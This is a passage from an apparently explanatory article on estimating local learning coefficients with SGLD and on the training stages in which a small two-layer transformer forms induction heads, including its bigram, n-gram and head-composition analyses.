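|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | 0.001 | The size of each move and of the added noise |
| Localization $\gamma$ | 100 | The pull back towards the checkpoint |
| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | 21.7 | The strength of the preference for low loss |
| Batch size $m$ | 100 texts | The noise in each gradient and loss |
| Steps per chain | 200 | The time available to explore |
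| Chains | 20 | The number of independent explorations to average |

Each chain starts at the checkpoint and provides one sample per step, so an estimate averages 4,000 losses. Estimates for all the checkpoints took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed for each checkpoint, so the chains at different checkpoints receive the same batches and the same noise. This makes the curve smoother, so its smoothness is not evidence that each estimate is precise.

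Hoogland and colleagues depart from the theory in setting the inverse temperature $\beta$. Lau and colleagues recommend $\beta=1/\ln n$, which for a million texts would make $n\beta$ about 72,000. Hoogland and colleagues replace $n$ with the batch size, which gives $n\beta=100/\ln 100=21.7$. They do this because a large $n\beta$ makes the gradient term so strong that the step size has to be tiny, and sampling then needs larger batches and longer chains. The lower value lets the sampler move faster, but also lets it reach much higher losses.

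Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways in which sampling can fail. In one, the gradient term is too large, so each step overshoots and the loss explodes. For a quadratic direction at the settings above, this happens when the curvature exceeds about 180. Lowering the step size helps, but making it too small causes another of these failures, in which the chains end before they have explored the neighbourhood and the estimate comes out too small. In a completely flat direction, the pull toward the checkpoint removes 5% of a chain's displacement per step, so the influence of its starting point fades over roughly 20 steps. With a step size 100 times smaller, that would take about 2,000 steps.

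If localization is too weak, a chain can escape to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which makes the estimate negative. A larger $\gamma$ prevents this, but one that is too large dominates the gradient, and the samples no longer reflect the loss landscape. For troubleshooting, Lau and colleagues suggest keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and adjusting the step size first, although they too used 100 for this language model.

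Plots of the loss along each chain help find settings that avoid these problems. The loss should rise from the checkpoint's value and level off. Lau and colleagues recommend discarding samples drawn before it levels off, because including them makes the estimate too low. Hoogland and colleagues tuned their settings on late checkpoints and then checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can make chains diverge near the start.

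These choices can greatly affect the estimate. Ji and colleagues estimated LLCs for the parts of Pythia 1B and compared averages over all steps with averages over the last 60 samples. Using only the later samples typically raised the estimates by a factor of 1.9 but hardly changed the ranking of the parts, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two rankings. This supports comparing estimates made with identical settings and being cautious about their absolute values.

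### How far do the samples move?

The LLC is defined in the limit of vanishingly small increases in loss, but the samples used to estimate it come from a region of finite size. With $\gamma=100$, a weight that doesn't affect the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 around its checkpoint value. That isn't obviously small in this model, because a random matrix applied to the 256-dimensional residual stream roughly preserves the scale of its input when the matrix entries are about 0.06.

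The published LLC estimate for Hoogland and colleagues' model rose by about 58 over the five stages of training. With their printed settings, the estimator multiplies the gap between the average sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss by 21.7, so this gap grew by about 2.7 nats, almost a third of the 8.5-nat loss from guessing uniformly at random. If they used those settings, the samples late in training are much worse language models than the checkpoint.

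The estimate is based on the difference between the average sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss, so a change in either can raise it. Over the same stages, the checkpoint's test loss fell by about 4.5 nats, so the average sampled loss fell by only about 1.8. The estimate rose because training improved the checkpoint much more than the perturbed versions of it. This helps show how much the model depends on precise weights, but the perturbations are fairly large, and the estimate may differ from the limit in the definition.

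Ji and colleagues report a similar problem in Pythia 1B. Under standard localization, the chains moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When localization was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected almost nothing except the localization term. These results show that a chain can stay numerically stable without staying local, but they don't directly test Hoogland and colleagues' estimates, because Ji and colleagues used values of $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ far from those used for the two-layer model.

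### Tests against known values

The best evidence that the estimates are accurate comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn. These networks can only represent linear functions, but their loss landscapes are highly degenerate, and Miki Aoyagi has derived a formula for their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues generated more than 500 such networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million weights, and found that the estimates closely matched the theoretical values, both at exact minima and at weights found by training.

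That is strong evidence that the method can work, but the conditions were easier than for the two-layer transformer. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler for each range of sizes, ran it for 10,000 to 50,000 steps with $\gamma=1$, and discarded the first 90% of the steps. The chains for the two-layer transformer had 200 steps and $\gamma=100$.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions. This is only a lower bound for the particular solution being tested, so the theoretical values were not quite the right target. They built a benchmark with a known exact LLC at each point. Plain SGLD gave accurate averages only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged. Its estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones.

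RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, a variant that adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings than plain SGLD and ordered more pairs of LLCs correctly. Its failures are also easier to notice. Plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values without obvious signs of trouble, so avoiding the three known failures doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In a four-layer attention-only transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the variant gave consistent curves for single attention heads over training, while plain SGLD did not. Some later work, such as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), uses preconditioned sampling.

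Existing proofs that SGLD converges don't cover these cases because they generally assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, which violates that assumption when $N > 1$. Hitchcock and Hoogland treat the sampler's success as an empirical fact that still needs an explanation.

Nobody knows the true LLC of a real transformer, so estimates can only be checked indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates with how far they could compress Pythia models before the loss rose by a set amount. If the interpretation of the LLC in terms of bits is right, models with higher LLCs should be harder to compress, and they found this in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. When they compressed models by storing the weights at lower precision,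 the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This suggests that the estimates track something real about the weights, though it can't confirm their absolute values.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The main difficulty is that the LLC is defined at a minimum, and a checkpoint in the middle of training isn't one. Training is still reducing the loss, so the samples drift downhill from the checkpoint, which lowers their average loss and therefore the estimate.

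Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the effect for a loss that is a pure slope with gradient $g$ and no curvature. In the notation used here, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=-\frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

A true LLC can't be negative, so this number reflects the slope and the sampler's settings. At the two-layer model's settings, a gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by 4.7. The effect can be much larger. In five small networks that Cai trained to recognise handwritten digits, the usual estimate averaged −3,161 after one pass through the data and became positive only after eight or nine passes.

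Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that, with strong enough localization, their estimates were stable throughout training. They also cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who got sensible estimates away from minima in small autoencoders. They suggest that the estimator might be measuring the LLC of some other landscape in which the checkpoint is at a critical point, but leave the question open.

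Stability is limited evidence that the estimate is meaningful, because strong localization produces stability either way. As $\gamma$ grows, the formula for a quadratic loss approaches $n\beta/2\gamma$ times the Hessian trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Strong localization therefore reduces the effect of the slope but also turns the estimate into a measure of curvature. The evidence from autoencoders is more relevant because it links changes in the estimate to known changes in a model, although those models are far simpler than a transformer.

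Another approach is to change the loss so that every checkpoint is a minimum. Ji and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, which measures how far the perturbed model's predictions have moved. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is a minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same idea to measure local volume without an "ad-hoc localizing term". With this change, the local learning coefficient is well defined at every checkpoint, but its meaning is slightly different. It measures how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the model's current predictions, including its mistakes.

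Hitchcock and Hoogland note that researchers who use LLC estimates mostly rely on their order, not their absolute values. For a curve over training, the order shows whether the estimate rises or falls from one checkpoint to the next. A constant bias would not change this order. But the slope changes during training, and so does the bias it causes, so the order is reliable only if the change in bias is small compared with the real change in the LLC.

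### Noise and the choice of baseline

The usual estimate subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, but it isn't clear that this is the right baseline when the checkpoint isn't at a minimum. In Cai's experiment, the usual estimate rose from 253 to 373 between epochs 40 and 100, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. When Cai instead subtracted the lowest loss found along each chain, the estimate fell from 117 to 91 over the same epochs. Both estimates used the same samples, so even the direction of a trend can depend on the baseline.

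In 2019, Toru Imai proposed a way to estimate the LLC without the baseline loss. In the derivation above, the excess loss has mean $\lambda/t$ and variance $\lambda/t^2$, so $(n\beta)^2$ times the variance of the sampled losses also estimates the LLC. The baseline is a constant, so subtracting it from every loss would not change the variance.

The variance of the losses includes noise from batch sampling, because each loss is computed on a random batch and would vary even if the weights stayed still. Cai's estimator, SIVE, measures this noise by evaluating each sampled setting of the weights on several fresh batches, and then subtracts it. In a toy problem with a true LLC of 0.5, the uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.8 and SIVE gave 0.58.

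In the digit networks, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks, but SIVE, which removes this noise, rose in all five after reaching a minimum between epochs 37 and 49.

The 77.5% doesn't apply to Hoogland and colleagues' curve. Their estimator uses the average loss, in which batch noise tends to cancel. Their low $n\beta$ limits the effect of the remaining noise, so an error of 0.01 nats in the average changes the estimate by only about 0.2. But batch noise also affects the gradients, and therefore the paths the chains take, and neither estimator corrects for that.

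Removing the noise also does not make a mid-training checkpoint a minimum. For a pure slope, the variance estimate has an error of the same size as the usual estimate's, but positive. The late rise in SIVE disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss changes, so the slope may have caused some of it. Cai therefore treats the result as a diagnostic that depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and reserves the name LLC for estimates at a minimum. The same caution applies to the two-layer transformer, where it is safest to read the estimated LLC as the loss's response to the same kind of perturbation at each checkpoint.

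## Where do the stage boundaries fall as induction heads form?

In the two-layer model, the estimated LLC rises for most of training, but the rise sometimes slows or stops, and once the estimate falls slightly. Hoogland and colleagues used these pauses to divide training into five stages, LM1 to LM5. Induction heads form in LM4, which runs from step 8,500 to step 17,000. That stage begins at a shallow minimum of the estimated LLC and ends where the curve levels off.

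### The training run

The attention layers contain only 16% of the model's 3,355,016 weights. The embedding and unembedding contain 76%, because each has 256 weights for each of the 5,000 tokens. Nearly all the rest are in the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position. The four heads that end up in the induction circuit (0:1, 0:4, 1:6 and 1:7) together have about 4% of the weights. The LLC estimator perturbs all the weights at once, so it isn't obvious in advance that the formation of these heads would affect the estimate much.

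Hoogland and colleagues trained the model for 50,000 steps on a filtered version of the Pile. Each step used 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, so training covered about 5.1 billion tokens. The model went through the data only once.

The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout training, so what happens at step 8,500 in the two-layer model isn't a response to a scheduled change in the training settings. That explanation is harder to rule out for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, whose learning rate was still ramping up when their phase change began.

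The checkpoints are also much denser than those of Olsson and colleagues' large models. Hoogland and colleagues saved one every 10 steps and used one every 100 steps for most of their analysis, which gives about 20 checkpoints in LM3 and 85 in LM4. Training time doubles over LM4, and the large models had about one checkpoint per doubling.

### How to find a boundary

In singular learning theory, learning can move from one kind of solution to another with a brief period of stability in between. Hoogland and colleagues therefore used a three-step procedure to find stage boundaries where the estimated LLC stops changing.

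1. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can follow a trend without assuming a particular formula for it.
2. Calculate the slope of the smooth curve against the logarithm of the training step.
3. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or where its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

The tolerance allows the procedure to detect plateaus. The slope passes through zero at a maximum or minimum, but it may never reach exactly zero when a curve rises, flattens and rises again. Requiring a local minimum keeps the procedure from marking several neighbouring checkpoints as separate boundaries.

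The logarithm compensates for the fact that everything changes more slowly late in training. If $t$ is the training step,

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\ln t}=t\,\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dt}.$$

The slope per step and the slope against $\ln t$ are zero at the same places, so the choice between them doesn't move a maximum or minimum of a given smooth curve. It does affect plateaus, because a fixed tolerance on the slope against $\ln t$ requires the slope per step to be 19 times smaller at step 17,000 than at step 900. It also changes which periods look steepest. The estimated LLC rose about four times as fast per step in LM2 as in LM4, but against $\ln t$ the rise was slightly steeper in LM4, with an average slope of 12.4 compared with 11.4 in LM2.

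The positions of the stage boundaries depend on the tolerance, smoothing, checkpoint spacing and time scale. Once researchers have fixed these, the procedure needs no further judgement. It does not use attention patterns or the ICL score, so it does not force a boundary to coincide with the formation of induction heads.

The comparison is less strict in the other direction, because Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then looked for changes in the model that matched them. They describe the match as rough and report no test of how often such a match would arise by chance.

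### The five stages

The table converts steps to tokens at 102,400 tokens per step.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens by the end | Change in test loss (nats) | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams and use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | −0.18 | −1.57 | Stronger previous-token heads |
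| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 1.74 billion | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 5.12 billion | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a maximum and a minimum of the smoothed curve. The boundary at step 900 lies between two rises, so it is a plateau and depends on the tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues think their small vocabulary may have made this plateau more prominent, because a larger vocabulary would make each bigram rarer. The boundary at step 17,000 also lies between two net rises. Hoogland and colleagues note that LM5 could be divided further, but the estimates are noisy late in training and they draw no conclusions from this.

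Induction heads form after most of the drop in loss. By step 8,500, the test loss had fallen by 3.73 nats, 83% of its total drop. LM4 accounts for only 9% of the total drop in loss but 15% of the total rise in the estimated LLC.

The timing agrees with Olsson and colleagues' results for small attention-only models, in which the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' formula, however, predicts that prefix matching starts at about 0.15 billion tokens, or step 1,400, for a batch size of 100 and a context length of 1,024. In the two-layer model, it started about six times later. The formula may not apply to this model, which is far smaller than the models used to derive the formula.

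### LM3 and LM4 up close

Some first-layer heads attend slightly more to the previous token during LM2. The previous-token scores of 0:1 and 0:4, the heads that become previous-token heads, then rise gradually through LM3 and LM4.

The previous-token heads are still getting stronger while the induction heads form, but later papers often simplify this. Wang and colleagues, for example, describe LM3 as the stage that develops previous-token heads and LM4 as the stage that develops induction heads.

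The prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 rise during LM4, while the ICL score falls. Olsson and colleagues saw the same combination in their phase change. Wang and colleagues also report that the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model around LM3.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same training run in *Embryology of a Language Model* and reported a similar chronology. Most of the change in prefix matching and the ICL score happens in LM4. K-composition between the previous-token heads and the induction heads starts rising much earlier, at around step 2,000, and its slope changes abruptly near step 8,500. The K-composition score involves no sampling, so a problem with the LLC estimator could not have produced the change in slope.

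*Embryology of a Language Model* also uses susceptibilities, which measure how one component of the model responds to a small change in the data distribution. The heads' average susceptibilities for induction patterns (uncommon token pairs that have already appeared in the context) began to rise slowly at about step 2,000, and the rise became rapid sometime before step 10,000. This supports the boundary less strongly than the K-composition score does, because researchers estimate susceptibilities with the same kind of local sampling as the LLC.

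Induction heads start to form at the stage boundary at step 8,500 and are largely in place at the next boundary, at step 17,000. The estimated LLC rises between the two boundaries, while the heads are forming. At step 8,500, the previous-token heads are still developing and the second-layer heads have barely begun to match prefixes.

A stage can also contain more than one event. Wang and colleagues found that head 1:7 forms several thousand steps before head 1:6, yet the LLC of the whole model has no boundary between them. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to be separated by plateaus, and they don't claim to have found every development. They also don't know why the estimated LLC falls during LM3, but they suggest it may be related to interactions between heads.

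### Separating the two losses

The estimated LLC depends on the gap between the average loss of the sampled weights and the loss of the checkpoint. Rearranging the estimator shows how much each of the two losses changed in a given stage:

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]=\Delta\ell_n(w^*)+\frac{\Delta\hat\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

This calculation is simple arithmetic on figures published by Hoogland and colleagues, though they don't make it themselves. The next table uses their value of 21.7 for $n\beta$ and takes the change in test loss as the change in the checkpoint's loss. All the numbers are in nats.

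| Stage | Change in checkpoint's loss | Change in gap | Change in average sampled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | −2.33 | +1.22 | −1.11 |
| LM2 | −1.22 | +1.04 | −0.18 |
| LM3 | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| LM4 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| LM5 | −0.34 | +0.08 | −0.26 |

In LM4, the checkpoint's loss fell by 0.40 nats while the average loss of the weights sampled around it hardly changed, so the estimated LLC rose. In LM3, the average loss of the sampled weights fell by about 0.25 nats, slightly more than the checkpoint's loss did, so the estimated LLC decreased.

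At a stage boundary, where the estimated LLC reaches a maximum or minimum, the checkpoint and its perturbed versions are improving at the same rate. Before step 8,500, the perturbed versions were improving slightly faster than the checkpoint. After that step, only the checkpoint kept improving.

The perturbations may destroy the induction circuit, since random changes to both layers could spoil the match between what the first layer writes and what the second reads. The arithmetic can't establish this, because the perturbations affect every weight in the model, and the sampled models might have kept some of the benefit of induction while becoming worse at something else. Measuring the ICL score and prefix matching on the sampled weights would test this directly.

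The pattern also appears before induction heads form. In LM2, the checkpoint improved by 1.22 nats, but the perturbed versions improved by only 0.18. Much of what the model learned in that stage was fragile too, at least under perturbations of this size.

The figure of zero for LM4 is approximate. Hoogland and colleagues measured the test loss on 512 texts but sampled weights using a separate set of a million lines from the filtered Pile, and the calculation assumes that the checkpoint's loss changed by the same amount on both. The value of $n\beta$ is also somewhat uncertain, since Wang and colleagues give the original value as 23. With that value, the average sampled loss fell by about 0.03 nats in LM4 and 0.25 in LM3. The two stages still differ, but a difference of a few hundredths of a nat is too small to interpret.

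### Do the boundaries recur in other training runs?

Hoogland and colleagues compared five training runs with different initial weights and batch orders. They found LM1 to LM4 in every run. In three of the five, LM5 split into two additional stages. They used fewer sampling chains for the additional runs, so the local learning coefficient estimates for those runs are noisier.

Wang and colleagues found less consistency when they trained three more models in the same way as the original. Some runs had no LM3, meaning that the LLC of the whole model didn't fall before induction heads formed. Two of the four runs, counting the original, developed two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two developed one of each.

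These reports conflict on whether LM3 always occurs. The runs could really differ, or the conflict could come from the sampler settings. Wang and colleagues used different settings, and the local learning coefficient falls so little during LM3 that this could affect whether the fall is detected.

| Setting | Hoogland and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | 21.7 | 30 |
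| Localization $\gamma$ | 100 | 200 |
| Chains | 20 | 4 |

The fall of 1.57 is about 3% of the rise before it. When Hoogland and colleagues estimated LLCs for a small transformer they trained on linear regression problems, estimates from different random sampling seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2. The noise in the language model's estimates could be smaller or larger, but a fall of 1.57 would be too small to detect from a single estimate with that much noise.

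This comparison overstates the problem, because the chains at every checkpoint share the same batches and noise. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints should therefore be similar and partly cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. A small dip could still come from one particular set of random draws, and smoothing would not reveal this. Repeating the whole curve with several sampling seeds would help to check.

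The evidence that the LLC stopped rising during LM3 is stronger than the evidence that it fell. If the estimate had kept rising at its average rate for LM2, measured against log time, it would have gained about 3, but it fell by 1.57. Even if the true change was zero, the rise stopped for a while before induction heads formed and then resumed.

### Other data and other sampler settings

Wang and colleagues also tested the boundaries by estimating the LLC of the original checkpoints on other data, including children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, text in several languages and computer code. Most of the non-code datasets gave curves that looked like the original shifted up or down. The development of induction stood out more in the curve for code, plausibly because code repeats variable names and other patterns.

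The dip in LM3 was less stable. It flattened out on the children's stories, the other languages and the code, and moved earlier on other datasets, to between steps 5,500 and 8,000. The fall was especially pronounced on the scientific abstracts, where Wang and colleagues describe it as extending further into LM4. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the dip moved earlier wherever it didn't flatten.

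Wang and colleagues think the boundaries changed mostly because they raised $n\beta$ from 23 to 30, not because of the data. They may be right, but they also changed the localization strength $\gamma$ and the number of chains, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of $n\beta$. Their settings raise the crossover curvature $\gamma/n\beta$ from 4.6 to 6.7, so their estimates give less weight to moderately curved directions. Using 4 independent chains instead of 20 would also make the random error of the average about 2.2 times as large, all else equal.

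The data must also matter to some extent, because Wang and colleagues used the same settings for all these datasets, but the dip flattened on some and was pronounced on others.

A shift of the minimum from step 8,500 to step 8,000 is only 0.05 billion tokens, so it hardly affects the conclusion that induction heads start to form near the end of the pause. But the exact step shouldn't be given much weight, and neither should the exact step at which LM4 ends. *Embryology of a Language Model* uses checkpoints at 9,000 and 17,500 for the ends of LM3 and LM4, and notes that the boundaries differ slightly between training runs.

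### Is the minimum specific to induction heads?

A one-layer model can't form ordinary induction heads, which makes it a useful comparison. Hoogland and colleagues trained one with 3,091,336 weights and found that its estimated LLC also dips, between steps 400 and 900. A bump in the loss follows the dip, as one does after LM3 in the two-layer model. At step 900, the one-layer model's predictions are closest to bigram statistics, and it is starting to use position and to improve on common n-grams.

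Hoogland and colleagues didn't investigate the cause of this earlier dip closely, and it may have nothing in common with the one in LM3. But it shows that a dip in the estimated LLC followed by a faster fall in the loss can occur without induction heads. The two-layer curve can show when to look for a change, but identifying that change as induction head formation depends on the attention scores.

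Their linear regression model develops in a partly similar way. The model, which has about 50,000 weights and includes MLP layers, learns to infer a linear rule from examples in its context. This ability appears in the second stage, while the estimated LLC rises by 149. As in the language model, in-context learning starts after a boundary, while the estimate is rising. The regression model's estimate then falls by 12.3 and 44.1 in the next two stages, so long falls can occur after the model has learned to use its context, as well as before.

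### What about larger models?

There seems to be no published LLC curve for a larger language model that shows a boundary as induction heads form. The most relevant curves come from Urdshals and colleagues, who estimated LLCs for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The estimates rose smoothly over training except in the models with 70 million weights or fewer.

These curves start too late to be evidence against a boundary. Their first checkpoint is at step 2,000, when a Pythia model has seen about 4.2 billion tokens, and Xu found a strong induction head in Pythia 1B after half that many. The smallest models have less regular curves, but these also start too late to show the onset of induction heads. Urdshals and colleagues say that at least one very large estimate for the 14-million-weight model probably came from unstable training.

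A proper test would need many early checkpoints. LM3 lasted about 0.2 billion tokens in the two-layer model, which Pythia models process in roughly 100 steps. A dip that short could easily fall between two of Xu's widely spaced checkpoints.

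## What does the model learn before induction heads appear?

Before the two-layer model forms induction heads, it learns which tokens tend to follow which. It then starts to use position and to complete common sequences of three or four tokens. Meanwhile, the second-layer heads that will become induction heads begin to read from first-layer heads, thousands of training steps before they show the induction attention pattern.

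### Which token follows which

To find out when the model learns bigram statistics, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows each other token in the training data. This gives a distribution $q(t'\mid t)$ over the tokens $t'$ that can follow $t$. Their bigram score compares this distribution with the model's prediction $p$ at position $k$ of a text:

$$B_k=-\sum_{t'}q(t'\mid t_k)\,\ln p(t'\mid t_1,\dots,t_k).$$

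The score is the loss the model would have if the next token depended only on the current one, averaged over 5,000 texts with one random position in each. It can't go below the entropy of the bigram frequencies $q$, and it equals that entropy only when the model's predictions match $q$ exactly.

The score reached its minimum, 0.3 nats above the floor, around step 900, at the end of LM1. At that point, the model gave a token drawn from $q$ about 26% less probability, in the geometric mean, than the bigram frequencies would.

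The bigram score rises again after step 900, which can happen without the model losing what it learned about bigrams. After "in", for example, the bigram frequencies spread the probability over many tokens. If the token before "in" was "L", a better model assigns high probability to "ux", to complete "Linux". This lowers its loss on real text but makes its bigram score worse.

The model could hardly have matched the bigram frequencies exactly, because there are 25 million possible pairs of tokens and every prediction has to pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream. This limit may explain part of the 0.3 nats. Unlearned rare bigrams or some early use of context would also raise the score, which doesn't distinguish between these causes.

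Hoogland and colleagues cut the GPT-2 tokenizer from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000, which splits many ordinary words. The small vocabulary may make the plateau at step 900 more prominent, and it also affects what the model has to learn. The predictions that improved in LM1 included the second halves of "te/ll", "ab/out" and "mot/ion", so some of what the model learns in LM1 is spelling. With a larger tokenizer, it would have less spelling to learn because common words would be stored whole.

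### Position and common phrases

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the model uses position by setting its positional embedding to zero and measuring the test loss at 13 token positions, from the 1st to the 1,000th. Zeroing the embedding barely changed the loss at any of these positions until the end of LM1, but raised it afterwards.

In this model, the positional embedding enters only the queries and keys, so it can affect where a head attends but not what it copies. The test therefore suggests that heads began to attend partly by position. They could already have been attending by content.

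The positional embedding also became more orderly. Each of the 1,024 positions has its own vector, and at the start of training these vectors point in random directions. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2% of the variation among them, compared with about 61% for a random walk. The vectors lay roughly along a curve, with neighbouring positions close together. Hoogland and colleagues point out that this would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens, as it must to predict an n-gram by itself.

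They measured n-grams with a second score. To get a list of common ones, they took the 50,257 entries in GPT-2's full vocabulary, which are roughly in order of how early the tokenizer merged them, and split each entry with the smaller tokenizer. For each length $n$, they kept the first 1,000 entries that split into $n$ tokens. The score is

$$\frac{\text{average loss at position } n \text{ of ordinary texts}}{\text{average loss on the last token of the } n\text{-grams}}.$$

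If the loss is 6 nats on ordinary text and 3 nats on the n-grams, the score is 2. Dividing by the n-gram loss is meant to separate progress on these sequences from a general improvement in using context, but it does so only partly. If both losses fell by 1 nat, the score would rise to 2.5 even though the model had improved no more on the n-grams than on ordinary text.

The scores for 3-grams and 4-grams improved greatly during LM2. In the sample texts, predictions also improved for "P/y/th/on", "h/on/or/able" and "dat/ab/ase". These are mostly single words because every n-gram on the list is one token in the full GPT-2 vocabulary. A model with that vocabulary wouldn't need to learn these n-grams, though it would have other common phrases to learn.

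Hoogland and colleagues say that predicting these n-grams requires the positional embedding. A rule that depends on "L" coming *immediately* before "in" does require it. But their test gives the model only a start marker and the n-gram itself, so a skip-trigram, which predicts "ux" when the current token is "in" and "L" appeared anywhere earlier, would score just as well. Zeroing the positional embedding gives stronger evidence that the model uses position.

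### The same steps in a one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues' one-layer and two-layer models both reached their lowest bigram scores, began to use position and started to improve on common n-grams at step 900, so these changes don't require a second layer.

A single layer can complete a 4-gram without any head using another head's output. At "th" in "P/y/th/on", one or more heads can attend to "P" and "y", and each of those tokens can add to the logit of "on".

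Because one layer is enough for these early steps, they are not specifically a preparation for induction heads. They are what this architecture learns first from this data, whether or not induction heads can follow. (Whether induction heads *need* any of these steps is a different question.)

The one-layer and two-layer models differ more in their estimated LLC than in their behaviour. Step 900 is the first stage boundary in the two-layer model but the second in the one-layer model, because the one-layer estimate also has a maximum at about step 400. The number of boundaries therefore does not equal the number of things a model has learned. This comparison uses only one run of each model.

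### Depth and training time

The order in which the two-layer model learns resembles what happens when researchers train separate models with more and more layers. Hoogland and colleagues credit this progression to Olsson and colleagues, but the analysis of the shallow models comes from the earlier paper by Elhage and colleagues. Leaving aside normalisation and position, they write the logits of a one-layer model at position $i$ as

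$$W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j,$$

where $t_i$ represents the token at position $i$, $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ is the unembedding.

A model with no attention layers has only the first term, which can represent bigram statistics. One layer of attention adds the second term, a sum over heads $h$, which lets the model represent skip-trigrams. A second attention layer makes induction possible.

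A two-layer model contains all of these terms from the start of training, but it learns to use the simpler ones first. A plausible reason is that an induction head helps only when several sets of weights in both layers are roughly right, while the embedding and unembedding can reduce the loss by themselves.

The match between depth and training time is not exact, because the n-gram score covers consecutive tokens, while skip-trigrams can have gaps. For a more direct comparison, Wang and colleagues trained zero-layer and one-layer models on the same data and measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from those of the smaller models during training. The two-layer model behaved first like the zero-layer model and then, until around LM3, like the one-layer model.

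The model retains simpler knowledge, such as bigram statistics, after induction heads form. Elhage and colleagues note that the direct path from the token embedding to the unembedding is present in transformers of every depth, where it tends to represent bigrams that more general rules don't cover.

### Early connections between the layers

Hoogland and colleagues found that heads 1:6 and 1:7, which later became induction heads, began to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2. This was at least 6,000 steps before prefix matching, the induction attention pattern, began to rise sharply. They tracked composition with K-composition scores, which measure how much a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output.

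Heads 1:6 and 1:7 continued to compose with the previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4, through LM3 and LM4. Their composition with other first-layer heads faded in later stages.

Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the model lays the foundations of the induction circuit before its outputs or attention patterns measurably change. This is reasonable only if they mean induction-related changes, because during the LM2 stage the model's n-gram predictions improved and some first-layer heads began to attend more to the previous token.

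Heads that don't end up in the circuit also show the early rise in composition. Hoogland and colleagues included head 0:0 for comparison. It never became a previous-token head, but the future induction heads still composed with it early on. Wang and colleagues looked at more pairs, including pairs with "multigram heads", which mainly predict common sequences of tokens that may have gaps ("multigrams"). Composition between multigram heads in the two layers was already high enough to fall during LM2. Composition between multigram heads and the future induction heads began to fall only in LM4, as the induction heads formed.

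It would have been hard to predict from the early rise alone which heads would form the circuit. Part of the rise may come from many heads reading and writing along the same directions. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings use a fairly small fraction of the residual stream, so some overlap is likely. The later change, when the links to the previous-token heads last and the others weaken, is more informative. Even that pattern partly results from how the heads were chosen, because Hoogland and colleagues used composition scores to help pick out the first-layer heads in the circuit. The previous-token scores identify the same two heads, so the choice doesn't rest on composition alone.

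In LM2, composition between the heads of the future induction circuit may also have helped the model predict n-grams at first. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the dataset and looked at the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. At step 8,500, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple multigrams. Head 0:7, which later specialised in matching brackets, was completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions".

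*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar change in what first-layer heads do. It describes a small transformer trained to label an item using labelled examples in its context. Before induction heads formed, the model learned to pick at random between the two labels in the context instead of among all five possible labels. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads helped reduce the loss directly, perhaps through skip-trigrams. By the end, they mattered almost entirely for what they passed to the second layer. Removing their direct contribution to the output at that point, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

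### Simpler solutions on Markov chains

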